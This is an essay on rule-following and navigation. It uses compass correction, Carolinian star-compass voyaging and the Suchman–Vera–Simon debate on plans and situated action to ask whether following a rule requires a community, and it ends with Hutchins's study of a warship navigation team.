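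A natural answer is that she was already disposed to subtract 12 before the occasion arose. Azzouni (2009), in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following*, finds three requirements in Kripke for this answer: it must cover new cases, show why her response is justified, and leave room for mistakes. Azzouni argues that new cases cause trouble whether or not there are infinitely many of them, although people often describe the problem as one about infinity, since there is no largest sum. The compass example supports his point, because westerly variation in whole degrees can take at most 180 values, yet almost all of them are new to her. A disposition is also a poor justification, because tending to subtract is not a reason to subtract. It leaves no room for mistakes either, because if she tends to add at four in the morning, a rule based on her tendencies would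 make 265 correct at that hour.

Blackburn thinks dispositions can do better than this. One of the navigator's dispositions is to withdraw her four o'clock answer when she checks it after some sleep. Somebody who followed the bent rule would also differ from her before the variation reached 12. In Blackburn's example, a foreman tells a bricklayer to add bricks to a stack two at a time, and the bricklayer takes this to mean two at a time up to a thousand and then four. He might well object that he cannot carry four. Likewise, a navigator with the bent rule would expect the heading on her chart to jump from 242 to 265 as the variation changed from 11 to 12, even though the boat had not turned.

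Blackburn therefore has good reason to say that secret followers of bent rules exist only in theory. But he agrees with Kripke that dispositions cannot explain what it is to be faithful to a rule, and so cannot explain why she *ought* to subtract. Kripke argued this point using the example of calculating machines. An electronic compass that adds westerly variation because its wiring is faulty may be physically identical to one an engineer designed to do so. The wiring counts as faulty only because of what somebody wanted from the device, as with the torpedo that chases a decoy.

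### The appeal to other navigators

Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, was to stop looking for a fact about the navigator's mind and ask when people are entitled to say that someone is following a rule. Instructors say a trainee is following the rule when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and correct her when her answers differ. A person considered in isolation has only her own confidence to go on. Wittgenstein had written that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it, and that nobody can therefore obey a rule "privately". Winch relies on the same thought when he claims that an isolated person has no standard to fall short of.

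But the sceptic can put his question to a whole profession. All the corrections navigators have ever made are finite and fit any number of bent rules, so Blackburn asks how adding more people could supply a fact that one person lacked. Agreement also doesn't make an answer right. Blackburn says that if everyone around him began saying that 57 and 68 make 5, he would still be correct to say 125. If every navigator began adding westerly variation tomorrow while the charts kept their labels, boats would miss islands. Blackburn contrasts arithmetic with an orchestra that has no score and no standard except harmony among the players. In such an orchestra, a musician who plays C sharp while the others play a chord of C major is wrong only because of what the others are playing.

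Kusch (2002), in *Normativity and Community*, a chapter of *Knowledge by Agreement*, uses a point made by Donna Summerfield to defend the appeal to other people. A community may be unable to tell what it agrees on from what is right, but each member can discover that the others do not accept what seemed right to her. That is enough for some questions. Chartmakers and navigators settle between them what "12 west" means, as the players settle what is in harmony, but their agreement does not settle whether the boat is heading for the island. McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, observes that being out of step with one's fellows is at best a thin substitute for being wrong about how things are.

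Blackburn also suggests that one person's past and present selves can do for each other what the members of a community do. The navigator can compare this morning's correction with the one she logged last night. Kusch replies, following Michael Esfeld, that other people can argue, insist and impose penalties, whereas a past self cannot answer back, so the present self always gets its way. A log entry can't argue, but the navigator can't decide where the coastline is, and Blackburn's best argument depends on consequences of this sort. Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes a sign in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, and asked what could make any entry wrong. Blackburn points out that the diarist does nothing with his entries, so no mistake could matter to him. Once someone uses such records to predict what will happen next, Blackburn writes, "System soon enforces recognition of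 fallibility."

### Castaways with a past

Those who think that rules need a community disagree about what ties to a community a rule-follower must have. Their usual test case is Daniel Defoe's Robinson Crusoe, who grows up in England and spends decades alone on an island after a shipwreck. Suppose that the navigator also ends up alone on an island, with her boat and compass intact. This is the weak version of the removal test. Kusch attributes to Norman Malcolm the view that a person can follow a rule only if she once belonged to a group whose members followed rules. She will always meet that condition. Kusch himself sets a stricter one, that she must now belong to a group in which others follow the very same rule.

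He argues that people settle what a rule requires as they apply it. He and his wife have a rule that they go running in the morning, and they find out what it requires only as hangovers, visiting relatives and Olympics broadcasts come up. If he had the rule on his own, whatever he decided about hangovers would be right, and he could never break it by mistake. The navigator's rule also leaves some things for her to decide, such as whether to round half-degrees and how old a chart to trust, since magnetic variation changes from year to year. But if she decides that 253 less 12 is 265, she will not find the island where that answer puts it.

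Colin McGinn asked believers in the community view to imagine that everyone else dies while one person sleeps. On Kusch's view, it seems, the navigator would wake up unable to follow the rule for westerly variation, although she would do the sum exactly as she did the day before. Kusch answers that anyone who finds this absurd is already assuming that following a rule depends only on the individual. That may be right, but an example about jogging is a weak reason to accept such a result. McGinn also argued that every rule must have had a first follower. Kusch replies that whoever invented rugby could not have played it alone. This reply is good for rugby but poor for compass correction, because the first person to think of correcting a compass could have done it by herself.

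Kripke's view of castaways is more lenient than Malcolm's or Kusch's. He allowed that a physically isolated Crusoe can count as following rules if he passes the tests we apply to one another, and said that in counting him we take him into our community. Kusch finds this incoherent, because our main test is to ask people to explain themselves, and nobody can ask Crusoe. Blackburn, by contrast, objects that we also use our community's standards when we judge that a deserted island has a tree on it, and no one supposes that the tree depends on us. Kloeg reports Paul Boghossian's further objection that Kripke claimed only to describe how we talk about meaning, and such a description could show that our language is not solitary, but not that a solitary language is impossible.

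### Someone solitary since birth

The strong version of the removal test again concerns the person who has always lived alone, found a compass on a beach and steers by her own 360 marks. Magnetic variation would not matter to her, because she has no chart drawn to true north. But she may have noticed on clear days that the islet where she collects eggs lies in the direction of the 265th mark, and she may steer by that mark when it is hazy.

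Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued in 1984 that such a person could follow a rule. Their Crusoe decorates the walls of his house by repeatedly copying a master pattern of dots and dashes. When he notices four dots where there should be three, he gets annoyed, rubs one out and checks the marks on either side. According to Baker and Hacker, his behaviour shows both that he is following a rule and what he counts as following it, whatever other people would say. Meredith Williams objected that nothing distinguishes correcting a mistake from changing the pattern. What looks like annoyance might be rebellion against the master pattern, and he might follow a new one on the next stretch of wall.

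Williams's objection works for the wall, because nothing else in this Crusoe's life depends on how many dots he paints, but it works less well for the woman with the compass. If she loses count, steers by the 241st mark and misses the islet, she can go home, recount the marks and set out again by the right one. Someone who was changing her pattern as she pleased would have no reason to keep returning to the mark that leads to the eggs.

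Blackburn uses an example he credits to Michael Dummett, in which a Crusoe alone since birth finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it whenever he likes, perhaps with the help of diagrams. Norman Lillegard found this ludicrous. He asked where such a person would get the idea that a cube has a solution, and allowed only that some moves might produce a result that pleased Crusoe or helped him survive. Kusch agrees, and compares the diagrams to the scent marks ants use to find their way back to food. We do not credit ants with ideas of correct and incorrect because they follow these marks.

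The islet example avoids part of Lillegard's objection, since a hungry person doesn't have to be taught what counts as getting there. The rest is more serious, because failing to reach something is not the same as doing something incorrectly. The desert ant on stilts fails to reach her nest, but we don't say she broke a rule. The woman on the beach, however, also asks why she failed. If the count was wrong, she corrects it. If it was right, she keeps to the 265th mark and looks for another cause, such as a current. In doing so, she treats the mark as a standard for her steering.

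Kusch also has an answer to examples like this. Grant Gillett described a solitary boy who stores dried fruit in pots dyed red. A change in his brain alters how he sees red, and he concludes that all his fruit has gone. He realises the fault is in himself when he bleeds an animal and the blood looks wrong. Kusch replies that anyone who can reason in this way must already have the idea of correctness, so the story cannot explain how the boy got it. This is a fair criticism of Gillett if he meant to explain where the idea comes from, but it does not show that the boy couldn't have the idea.

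Azzouni gives the most detailed account of how someone could correct himself without company. He imagines a series of Crusoes who count coconuts and avoid tigers. When one of them is tired, he uses his words differently and calls some squirrels "coconuts", and they bite him. He notices that he does better when he relies on his rested judgments, so he lets them overrule the others, though he cannot step outside his own words to compare them with the world. A more lifelike Crusoe has no such insight into his own tendencies. He takes things to be one way, later finds that they were another, and says that he made a mistake. Azzouni holds that this way of talking makes sense if Crusoe's corrections generally make him more successful at getting what he wants. What counts as success depends on Crusoe's wants, but whether he has succeeded is an objective fact.

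The woman's dealings with the islet fit this account well, but the account has an awkward consequence, which Azzouni accepts. His lifelike Crusoe believes that "coconut" has meant the same thing all along, but its meaning has shifted as his tendencies changed. If the same is true of the woman's marks, she has been replacing less useful habits with more useful ones, rather than trying to follow one rule and sometimes failing. A wrong method can also succeed. A navigator who wrongly adds westerly variation will still reach her island if a current happens to push her back by the right amount. She is unlikely to be so lucky on every passage, so Azzouni's test becomes more reliable the more often she sails.

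Defenders of the community view can still say that nobody would get this far alone, and they may be right. Kloeg notes a consensus that children raised by animals do not acquire language. Leslie Stevenson, whom Kusch quotes, thought that solitary rule-followers were psychologically impossible, and doubted that our concepts contain any guidance on how to describe them. But if people need company to learn to follow rules, that is a causal dependence, and it does not show that following a rule consists in having company. Which rule the woman on the beach is following, however, can depend constitutively on other people. She can steer by her 265th mark, but she cannot apply the variation on a chart, because "12 west" has no meaning apart from what chartmakers use it for.

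### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

McDowell thinks that Kripke should never have accepted the sceptic's paradox. Immediately after stating it, Wittgenstein wrote that it rests on a misunderstanding, and that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". If understanding a rule always meant interpreting it, each interpretation would need another, and no rule would ever require anything. To stop this regress, we would have to imagine a final interpretation that nobody could misread, and we would end up picturing the rule as an impossibly rigid machine. McDowell avoids both problems by rejecting the assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. An experienced navigator who sees "12 W" on a chart subtracts 12 without first interpreting it, because that is what she learned to do when she learned to read charts.

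This is a good answer to the sceptic, whose argument works only against interpretations, but it leaves the isolated person's position less clear. McDowell explains this kind of understanding by training in a shared custom. That fits the castaway, who had the training, but leaves open whether the woman on the beach could have trained herself. *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* also takes seriously the worry that McDowell has merely brought back the platonism that Wittgenstein attacked, on which a rule already contains all its applications. Lane goes further than McDowell and argues that Wittgenstein thought the sceptic's demand was nonsense. If so, the demand poses no real question for either platonism or the agreement of a community to answer.

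Pettit, who found Winch persuasive on individual minds, agrees in *Pettit's Wittgenstein* that people must be able to follow some rules without interpreting them, but he wants to know what guides them when they do. He distinguishes rules that a person follows by consulting a definition from basic rules, for which she has no definition. A navigator correcting a compass heading follows a defined rule, since she can look up the formula. But the formula mentions west and subtraction, and if she defines those too, her definitions will use other words. At some point she has to recognise that something is so without a formula, and Wittgenstein's problem arises at that point.

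According to Pettit, people mostly follow basic rules out of habit, without constant attention, and they still count as following a rule if something would alert them when the habit went wrong. A navigator who corrects headings without thinking is still following the rule if she would stop and redo the calculation if she saw that her plotted track crossed a headland.

Pettit thinks that a creature can respond reliably to a class of things without having the kind in mind. Experimenters can train a pigeon to peck at pear-shaped boxes, but it reacts to each box as it comes and need have no idea of the shape they share. He thinks people go further when they act together. Two hunters who agree to look for a certain kind of animal must both have the kind in mind, and each must assume that the other does. Here he relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who found that children between one and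 three build towers and roll balls together, which other primates generally do not do. But if the hunters disagree about whether an animal is a "tigroo", each may go by her own sense of the word and drop the matter. She could then never be wrong, because nothing but her own sense of the word would count against her. In Pettit's account, a third practice, teaching and learning, makes it possible to get the kind wrong.

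Nobody can lose the hunters' game, because nothing happens to a hunter who misuses the word. The woman on the beach can miss the islet when she steers for it alone, and sometimes does. Pettit's argument is therefore stronger for words like "game" and "tool", where other speakers are the main check on how someone uses them, than for a mark that leads her either to food or to open water.

Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, gives a different reason for thinking that rules are social. The rules of a living language change as people use it, so speakers must continually calibrate their behaviour to one another's. Sailors calibrate a compass by turning the boat through a full circle, comparing the readings with landmarks whose bearings they know, and writing the differences on a deviation card. Huemer's point holds for what sailors mean by "deviation", which a speaker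 can only learn from other speakers. But even if the whole crew agreed on a reading of 250, they would have to correct it if the landmarks gave 253.

### One reading, two actions

The oldest clear descriptions of the magnetic compass come from China, where people used it for more than steering. Around 1088 the scholar and official Shen Kuo wrote that diviners rubbed a needle with lodestone to make it point south, and that it usually pointed slightly east of south, a difference now called magnetic variation. About thirty years later Zhu Yu reported that ships' pilots looked at a south-pointing needle when the sky was overcast. Geomancers, the practitioners of feng shui, used the compass to site houses and graves so that the occupants or their descendants would benefit from the flow of *qi*, or vital breath.

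Pilots and geomancers came to use the same 24 directions, each 15 degrees wide and most named after calendar characters. The character *you* stands for due west. A pilot who reads *you* over the bow is steering west, while a geomancer who reads it along the axis of a grave is choosing which way the grave will face. Both could be using the same instrument, with the needle in the same place on the dial.

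One explanation is that the pilot and the geomancer have different purposes. In *Technical Functions* (2010), the philosophers of technology Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas hold that using an artefact means carrying out a use plan, a series of considered actions that includes handling the object and aims at a goal. Designers usually devise the plan and pass it on with the object, but users can also make up their own. The pilot plans to keep the bow on *you* until he sights land. The geomancer plans to set the compass level on the site, read off the axis, and weigh it against the shape of the hills and the birth dates of the family. On this account, the compass has two functions because it is used in two plans, although its mechanism is the same in both.

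This theory applies easily to a person alone. The woman on the beach knows nothing of what the makers of her compass intended, but she has a plan for using it and can judge whether the plan is likely to work. She does not need Houkes and Vermaas's distinction between rational and proper use, however. Use is proper when it follows a plan that other people accept for objects of that kind, so someone who opens a tin of paint with a screwdriver may be using the screwdriver rationally but improperly. If the woman used her compass to hold down a mat, she might regret scratching the glass, but she would not be misusing the compass by anyone's standards.

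The pilot and the geomancer differ in what they are trying to do, but purposes alone do not explain the difference, because the geomancer's purpose is available only within a practice. Suppose a man borrows a geomancer's compass and buries his dog facing *you* because it liked to watch the sunset. He takes the same reading a geomancer would, along the same kind of axis, but he has not sited the grave by geomancy. If geomancy had never existed, he could not have intended to, just as no one could intend to survey a parish boundary in a world without parishes. The pilot can intend to go west without any such practice.

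A pilot and a geomancer would also discover their mistakes in different ways. A pilot who misreads the dial by one character is 15 degrees out. After 10 miles he will be about 2.6 miles from where he thinks he is, and he may realise this from looking at the coast before anybody tells him. A geomancer who makes the same mistake also sets the grave 15 degrees out, and a surveyor who knew nothing of geomancy could measure that. But the surveyor could not tell him that *you* was the right direction for this family's grave. The family may later blame the mistake for a run of bad luck, but they need a geomancer, or a geomancer's manual, to find out which way the grave should have faced.

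## A Micronesian navigator and a European one

Sailors in the Caroline Islands of the western Pacific cross long stretches of open sea using a mental compass, a set of 32 directions, most of them named after stars, that every navigator knows by heart. In 1964 the American anthropologist Thomas Gladwin compared how men from Truk (now Chuuk), one of the island groups in the chain, and a European navigator find a distant island. His comparison became well known outside anthropology because it seemed to show that people can pursue the same purpose in two fundamentally different ways.

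Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) begins with the anthropologist Gerald Berreman's summary of Thomas Gladwin's comparison. The European navigator draws a course on a chart, relates every move to it and tries to stay on it. When something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he acts. The Trukese navigator starts with the objective of reaching an island. He sets off towards it and responds to the wind, waves, currents, birds and stars as he meets them. He can point to the island whenever someone asks, but he cannot describe his course. Gladwin wrote that the whole process goes forward "without any planning", unless the intention to go to a particular island counts as a plan.

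On this description, the European resembles a torpedo that a gyroscope holds to a preset course, and the Trukese navigator resembles one that homes on the sound of a ship. But the island is below the horizon for most of the voyage, so he has nothing to home on. Like the desert ant, he has to keep track of his own travel. Whether he has a plan depends largely on how he does this, and Berreman's summary leaves that out.

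### A compass of rising and setting stars

A star rises at the same point on the eastern horizon every night and sets at a matching point in the west. Goodenough (2011), in *Navigation in the Western Carolines*, describes how navigators use these points as a compass. The Pole Star gives north, and the Southern Cross gives south when it stands upright. Most of the other compass points are risings and settings, such as "the rising of Vega" in the north-east and "the setting of Vega" in the north-west. Navigators treat the 32 points as evenly spaced, which puts them 11.25 degrees apart.

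The stars do not all rise exactly at the compass points named after them. Navigators take Altair to rise due east, for example, but it rises about nine degrees north of east. Goodenough therefore agrees with the anthropologist Charles Frake that the stars give the compass points their names but do not mark their positions. He thinks the mismatch causes little trouble at sea, probably because navigators have learned from experience which star course leads to which island.

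A star is a good guide only while it is low in the sky, so a navigator has to know which other stars follow the same path and can replace it. For each star point on the horizon, he also learns the opposite point and the two at right angles to it. If cloud hides the star ahead, he can keep his heading by holding another star over the stern or the side of the canoe. By day he relies heavily on ocean swells. Navigators recognise up to eight of these, one from each eighth of the horizon, and check their directions against the stars when they can. A navigator can then keep the canoe at the same angle to a swell after the stars have faded.

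### Eight drags from Puluwat to Tol

The star compass gives a navigator his heading but not the distance he has covered. To track distance, Carolinians use a method called *etak*, or "dragging". The navigator picks a reference island well to one side of his route and follows the change in its bearing as he travels. Goodenough explains the idea with a journey from Boston to New York, during which Albany's bearing from the traveller shifts gradually from west to north.

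Goodenough also describes a Carolinian voyage from the atoll of Puluwat to Tol, an island in the west of Truk. Tol is 160 miles from Puluwat, almost due east, under the rising of Altair. The reference island is Pisaras, 120 miles from both places. It lies under the rising of Vega as seen from Puluwat and under the setting of Vega as seen from Tol. During the voyage, the bearing of Pisaras passes through seven other points: the risings of Cassiopeia, of the main star in Ursa Major and of Kochab in Ursa Minor, then the Pole Star, then the settings of the same three in reverse order. These points divide the voyage into eight stages, or drags, which Goodenough puts at roughly 20 miles each.

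Trigonometry shows how rough this figure is. Pisaras is √(120² − 80²), or about 89, miles north of the midpoint of the voyage. When its bearing is *θ* degrees from north, the canoe is 89 tan *θ* miles from the midpoint. At either end of the voyage *θ* is about 42 degrees, so dividing the total change in bearing into eight equal parts makes each about 10.5 degrees. The drags are then about 16.5 miles long in the middle of the voyage and 25.5 miles at the ends.

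The navigator estimates how far the canoe has come and infers which star Pisaras must now be under. He cannot work out his position from the island's bearing, because Pisaras is far below the horizon even when he is closest to it. If the canoe makes five miles an hour, he reckons after about five hours that Pisaras has moved to the rising of Cassiopeia. If the wind then drops, he allows more time for the next drag. Because he learns nothing new about his position from the reference island, it need not exist. No island is conveniently placed for the voyage north to Guam and Saipan, so navigators use imaginary "ghost islands".

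He can check his reckoning at some points on the voyage. As he leaves Puluwat, he sets his course by lining up landmarks behind him. When the island is only just visible, he looks back along the canoe from bow to stern. If Puluwat is not directly astern, a current is pushing him sideways. He measures the error with his hand at arm's length, which covers about one point of the compass, and adjusts his heading. Ideally the first drag ends as Puluwat disappears, and the second ends as far from land as land-based birds go to feed. Birds should appear again at the start of the seventh drag, and Tol at the start of the eighth. If they don't, he knows he is off course.

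The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, who later studied a naval navigation team, tried to work out from published descriptions how the navigators think. *Sailing the open ocean without instruments* reports that once they are out of sight of land, they imagine the canoe as stationary and the islands as moving, with those ahead coming towards the canoe and those to the side sliding past. Hutchins argues that this makes the problem simpler. The star points stay in the same directions however far the canoe travels, so a navigator who imagines the canoe as still only has to picture Pisaras sliding along the horizon from one star to the next. Someone who pictures a canoe crossing a chart has to work out the direction of Pisaras again from each new position. Hutchins adds that he cannot be sure of his account, because he never sailed with the navigators.

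Gladwin had seen the moving islands as a sign that different cultures can train people to think differently. Goodenough replies that he knows of no other way to use a compass. Anyone with a compass is at its centre, and the bearings of other places change as he travels. A distinction in UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 2*, a student guide to Hutchins's later book, makes the two views easier to reconcile. The guide describes the Western and Micronesian systems as similar in what they compute but very different in how they represent it. Halfway through the voyage, a European and a Carolinian would both conclude that Tol was 80 miles to the east.

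### Whether the navigator has a plan

Before he leaves Puluwat, the navigator has a star to steer by, a reference island, a number of drags and some idea of what he should see in each. He may intend to start on one star and change to another at a certain drag. If the wind is against him, he has to zigzag, and he may arrange the zigzags so that he crosses the direct line to Tol at the beginning of each drag. This is a plan by any ordinary standard. Gladwin was writing about Truk, not Puluwat, but Goodenough found the same basic system in use throughout the western Carolines.

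Gladwin's later work on Puluwat also counts against his claim. Stahl, in *Cognitive Processes in Navigation* (1977), collects passages from Gladwin's book *East Is a Big Bird* (1970). According to these passages, a navigator should be able to readily list the stars for the passages between an island and all the others, in both directions. At sea he holds the canoe on course and keeps a running estimate of its position. Someone who can do this can presumably describe his course.

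But he cannot say in advance how many hand-widths he will have to allow for the current, and he may be unable to explain how he recognises a swell from the motion of the hull. Gladwin was right that much of the skill lies in responses like these, but they are not unique to the Pacific. Stahl compares the Puluwat navigators with the Mississippi steamboat pilots whom Mark Twain described in 1875. The pilots memorised twelve hundred miles of river and also sensed things about the water that they could not put into words. A navigator can also plan explicitly without a European chart. *Polynesian Wayfinding*, the Polynesian Voyaging Society's account of how present-day Hawaiian crews navigate without instruments, lists designing a course strategy with a reference course as the first step.

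The Carolinian evidence therefore does not fit the contrast between having a plan and having only an objective. The two navigators do differ in where they keep their reckoning. The European keeps his on a chart, where a shipmate can check it, while the Carolinian keeps his in his head, so others know it only if he chooses to explain it.

### Plans as resources for action

Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, used Gladwin's contrast in the preface to *Plans and Situated Actions* to argue that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, "however planned or unplanned". The European has a charted course, but he too has to deal with waves that are not on the chart. Her argument therefore still holds even though Carolinians were found to plan, provided that plans do not by themselves produce what people do.

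Many cognitive scientists of the time thought that plans controlled people's actions. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had defined a plan as a hierarchical process that controls the order in which an organism performs a sequence of operations, much as a program does in a computer. Suchman objected that people often act intentionally without a plan, as when a driver brakes for a child who has run into the road. She also pointed out that people say very little about an action when they state their intention. A navigator who announces that he is going to Tol has not said how he will move the steering paddle when a wave lifts the stern. In her view, statements of intention are useful because they are vague, which lets people say what they intend without knowing what conditions they will meet.

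Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action, not the mechanism that produces it. People use them to think about what they are going to do, and later to explain what they did. On this view, the eight drags help the navigator organise his voyage and judge his progress, but they do not produce his steering. Anscombe would have agreed with part of this, since she denied that an intention is an extra ingredient in an action. Suchman went further and argued that people settle what an action means through their dealings with one another.

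Suchman illustrated this with a conversation between two secretaries, recorded by the linguist John Gumperz. One asked whether the other would be there for ten minutes, and the other told her to go ahead and take her break. The first then said that she would be outside on the porch, which confirmed that she had been asking her colleague to stay in the office. Gumperz doubted that anyone could write a rule for interpreting such questions that was general enough to cover other situations yet specific enough to predict the answer. Suchman inferred that the secretaries understood each other by drawing on their situation rather than by applying general rules for recognising plans, and that each could use the other's response to check whether she had understood.

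The practical target of her argument was a help system her colleagues were designing for a large photocopier. Customers had complained that the copier was too complicated, and the designers hoped a computer could coach them by working out what they were trying to do. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 edition of her book, Suchman recalls that the system could detect only actions that changed the machine's state. If a user stood frowning at the instructions, a colleague beside her could see that something was wrong, but the help system could not.

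### The dispute of 1993

In *Situated Action* (1993), the psychologist Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defended the view that Suchman had attacked. They held that people and intelligent machines are both symbol systems, meaning systems that store patterns standing for things, compare and change those patterns, and use them to control action. The patterns need not be words, and a person need not be aware of them.

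Vera and Simon's main example of Suchman's mistake was her description, in the 1987 edition of her book, of a canoeist who plans a route through rapids but, once in them, effectively abandons the plan and relies on skill. They replied that it would be foolish to enter dangerous rapids expecting to abandon the plan. They argued that a plan is a strategy for choosing each action using current information, rather than a fixed sequence of movements, and that a good plan covers how to recover from going off course. This fits the voyage to Tol well, since the navigator plans for adjustments whose size he does not yet know. But the two sides are closer here than they appear, because Suchman had allowed, as Vera and Simon acknowledged in a footnote, that the canoeist's plan may determine the position from which the canoe enters the rapids.

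Vera and Simon also gave a more formal argument, using the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. One program solves the puzzle by breaking it into smaller tasks and keeping a list of the unfinished ones. It never needs to check the pegs, so if somebody moved a disk, it would continue with a list that no longer matched the puzzle.

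Another program keeps no such list. It looks for the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and moves it there if it can. If something is in the way, it finds the largest disk blocking the move and tries to move that one to the spare peg, and so on until it finds a disk that is free. With three disks, the middle disk blocks the large one and the small disk blocks the middle one, so the program moves the small disk first. It checks the pegs again after every move, so if somebody interferes, it continues from the new position. It responds to conditions as they arise, much as Gladwin's Trukese navigator was supposed to, yet it works entirely by manipulating symbols.

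Vera and Simon's other examples included Navlab, a robot vehicle that drove itself along a half-mile suburban route with three intersections. In one version, a neural network kept the vehicle on the road by reacting to camera images. The network could not plan a left turn to reach a destination, so a separate system with a map took over for route choices. Navlab needed to respond quickly to the road and follow a plan, as the navigator needs to feel the swell and count drags.

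Clancey (1993), in his own *Situated Action*, answered that Vera and Simon had defended something nobody disputed. He accepted that a symbolic program can model human behaviour and sometimes control a useful robot. But a model that reproduces a person's pattern of behaviour need not work the way the person does. Clancey thought that the brain coordinates perception and movement directly, forming new patterns of activity each time, without first producing and then consulting a description of the world.

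Clancey also distinguished first-person representations, which a creature uses as representations, from third-person ones, which only a scientist finds in it. When a biologist reads a stretch of DNA as a code for a protein, the biologist has a first-person representation, but the code in the organism is third-person because the organism does not read it. The ant's running total would also be third-person, because researchers describe it as a distance but the ant does not. The navigator's eight drags are first-person, since he can recite them, teach them and notice that he has miscounted. Clancey objected that Vera and Simon used "symbol" for both kinds, which made vending machines, cats and people sound alike.

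Suchman replied in the same issue, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993), and drew on the exchange in the 2007 edition of her book. She left the original argument unchanged in that edition because she believed it still held. Her new statement of the problem was that instructions and plans presuppose actions they cannot fully specify. Vera and Simon could accept this, since a strategy that responds to new information does not specify in advance what that information will be.

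This dispute conflates two questions. The first is what mechanism links the navigator's feeling a change in the swell to his moving the paddle. Vera and Simon showed that a system that uses stored symbols can behave flexibly, so the navigator's flexibility does not show that he has no plans in his head. Clancey was right that this does not establish how the navigator's brain works. That would take evidence about brains, which Gladwin's contrast does not provide.

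The other question is about intelligibility, or how people know what someone is doing. A complete model of the second secretary's brain might explain why she thought of the break, but it would not show that she had understood her colleague correctly. We would also need to know what the first secretary meant, and the first secretary's next remark is good evidence of that. Suchman's claim that people settle meaning together is persuasive for requests like this one, because a request is addressed to somebody who can take it up, question it or misunderstand it. It is less persuasive for a voyage to Tol, because the navigator is still trying to reach the same place if his crew misunderstand why he has changed course.

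### Learning the star compass

The navigator can have that aim without any special teaching, but he could not have acquired his compass without it. In "Island Looking", the exercise navigators consider fundamental, a pupil imagines himself on one island and goes round the 32 points, naming the nearest place under each. He then does the same for every other known island. In another exercise, he imagines reaching out along a star course with a breadfruit-picking pole and picking off the islands one by one. Some exercises use secret names taken from holes in the reefs, so that navigators can discuss routes in front of others without being understood.

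Navigators also preserve some of their knowledge in chants, which pupils memorise before they know what the words mean. If a teacher dies before explaining a chant, the pupil has to work out a meaning for himself. Goodenough notes that the pupil's interpretation may be quite different from the old one and still work at sea.

Navigators' accounts vary more where voyages cannot test what they learn. Riesenberg (1972), in *The Organization of Navigational Knowledge on Puluwat*, got most of his information from two men of the same school, yet the details they gave often differed considerably. He also found that the places where their courses met generally corresponded poorly to known features of the seabed. Goodenough reports that rival schools share a practical core and differ mainly in myths, rituals, chants and living seamarks. The seamarks include a shark that moves lazily and a lone, noisy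 bird, each supposed to live in a particular place. Navigators hope to meet one if they are lost, but do not sail out to look for them. An error about the shark could therefore last for generations, while a voyage to Tol would soon expose an error in the star course.

A pupil has to prove himself at sea as well as in recitation. He might make a direct voyage of 130 miles from Puluwat to Satawal, after which senior navigators initiate him as a *palú*. From then on he eats separately prepared food with them in the canoe house. He must observe taboos about food and sex, and know the spells that are supposed to prevent storms and repel sharks. Goodenough compares his new standing to having a doctorate or a licence to practise medicine. Before he drew his famous contrast, Gladwin (1958) had already argued in *Canoe Travel in the Truk Area* that long voyages were possible only through the combined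 effects of canoe design, navigation, personality and social organisation.

The removal test separates the navigator's standing from his skill and his aim. If everyone else vanished while he was at sea, he could still steer by the rising of Altair, count his drags and reach Tol. He would still have passed his test voyage, but nobody would be left to treat him as a *palú*. In the strong version, where he has never met another person, he could not have become a *palú*, because initiation requires other people. He could still want to reach an island, and if he noticed that a bright star rose behind it, he could steer by that star.

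He would not, however, be steering on "the rising of Altair" as Carolinians use the phrase. For them it is the eastern point of a compass, with fixed relations to 31 other points, and not just the place where Altair comes up. Nobody could find this compass on a beach, as the solitary woman in the earlier example found a magnetic one. It would cease to exist if navigators stopped teaching it and left no record, even though the stars would rise as before.

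A solitary person might conceivably invent a star compass. Having some star compass would then depend on other people only causally, because few people, if any, could invent one alone. Using the Carolinian compass depends on other people constitutively, because its points are the ones that Carolinian navigators have named and taught. People elsewhere can also learn it through teaching alone. In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from Satawal, guided the voyaging canoe *Hōkūleʻa* from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments. According to the Polynesian Voyaging Society, the Hawaiian navigator Nainoa Thompson later developed a star compass that incorporated principles from Piailug's, and Hawaiian crews now learn to steer by it.

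## The navigation team of a US warship entering harbour

When a large US warship entered harbour in the 1980s, up to ten people shared the work of finding her position, and some of them handled only a few digits of it. A Carolinian navigator, by contrast, can take a canoe to Tol with the whole reckoning in his head. Edwin Hutchins never sailed with the Carolinians, but he did go to sea with the warship's crew. He recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that he first watched a navy navigation team in 1980, during a break from studying the men who ran a ship's steam plant. In 1984 the Navy laboratory in San Diego that employed him as a civilian psychologist let him study whatever he liked, and he chose navigation. He set out to learn how individuals think at work, and realised only after his first period at sea that the team was dividing the thinking among its members. He recorded the crew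 on tape and gave their ship, an amphibious helicopter transport, the pseudonym USS *Palau*.

### A fix every three minutes

In open water one person usually does all the navigating. Near land a ship can run aground within minutes, so the team on the *Palau* fixed the ship's position about every three minutes by crossing lines of bearing on a chart. Charles Bazerman, reviewing the book in a 1996 *Review Symposium*, counts up to ten people in the full team. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, says about five work directly on the bearings.

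The plotter, who stands at the chart, starts the cycle by picking three landmarks that the chart shows and that the crew should be able to see from where he expects the ship to be. Two bearing takers stand outside, one on each side of the bridge. Each has an alidade, a telescopic sight with a scale that the ship's gyrocompass controls. A gyrocompass finds true north with a spinning wheel instead of a magnet, so its readings need no correction for variation or deviation. When the recorder signals over a telephone circuit, the bearing takers line up a hairline with their landmarks, read the scale and report the numbers. The recorder writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each number on a hoey, a protractor with a long arm, and draws a line through the landmark on the chart. Another sailor measures the water's depth, which the team can compare with the chart. The plotter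 then projects where the ship will be in three minutes and picks the next landmarks.

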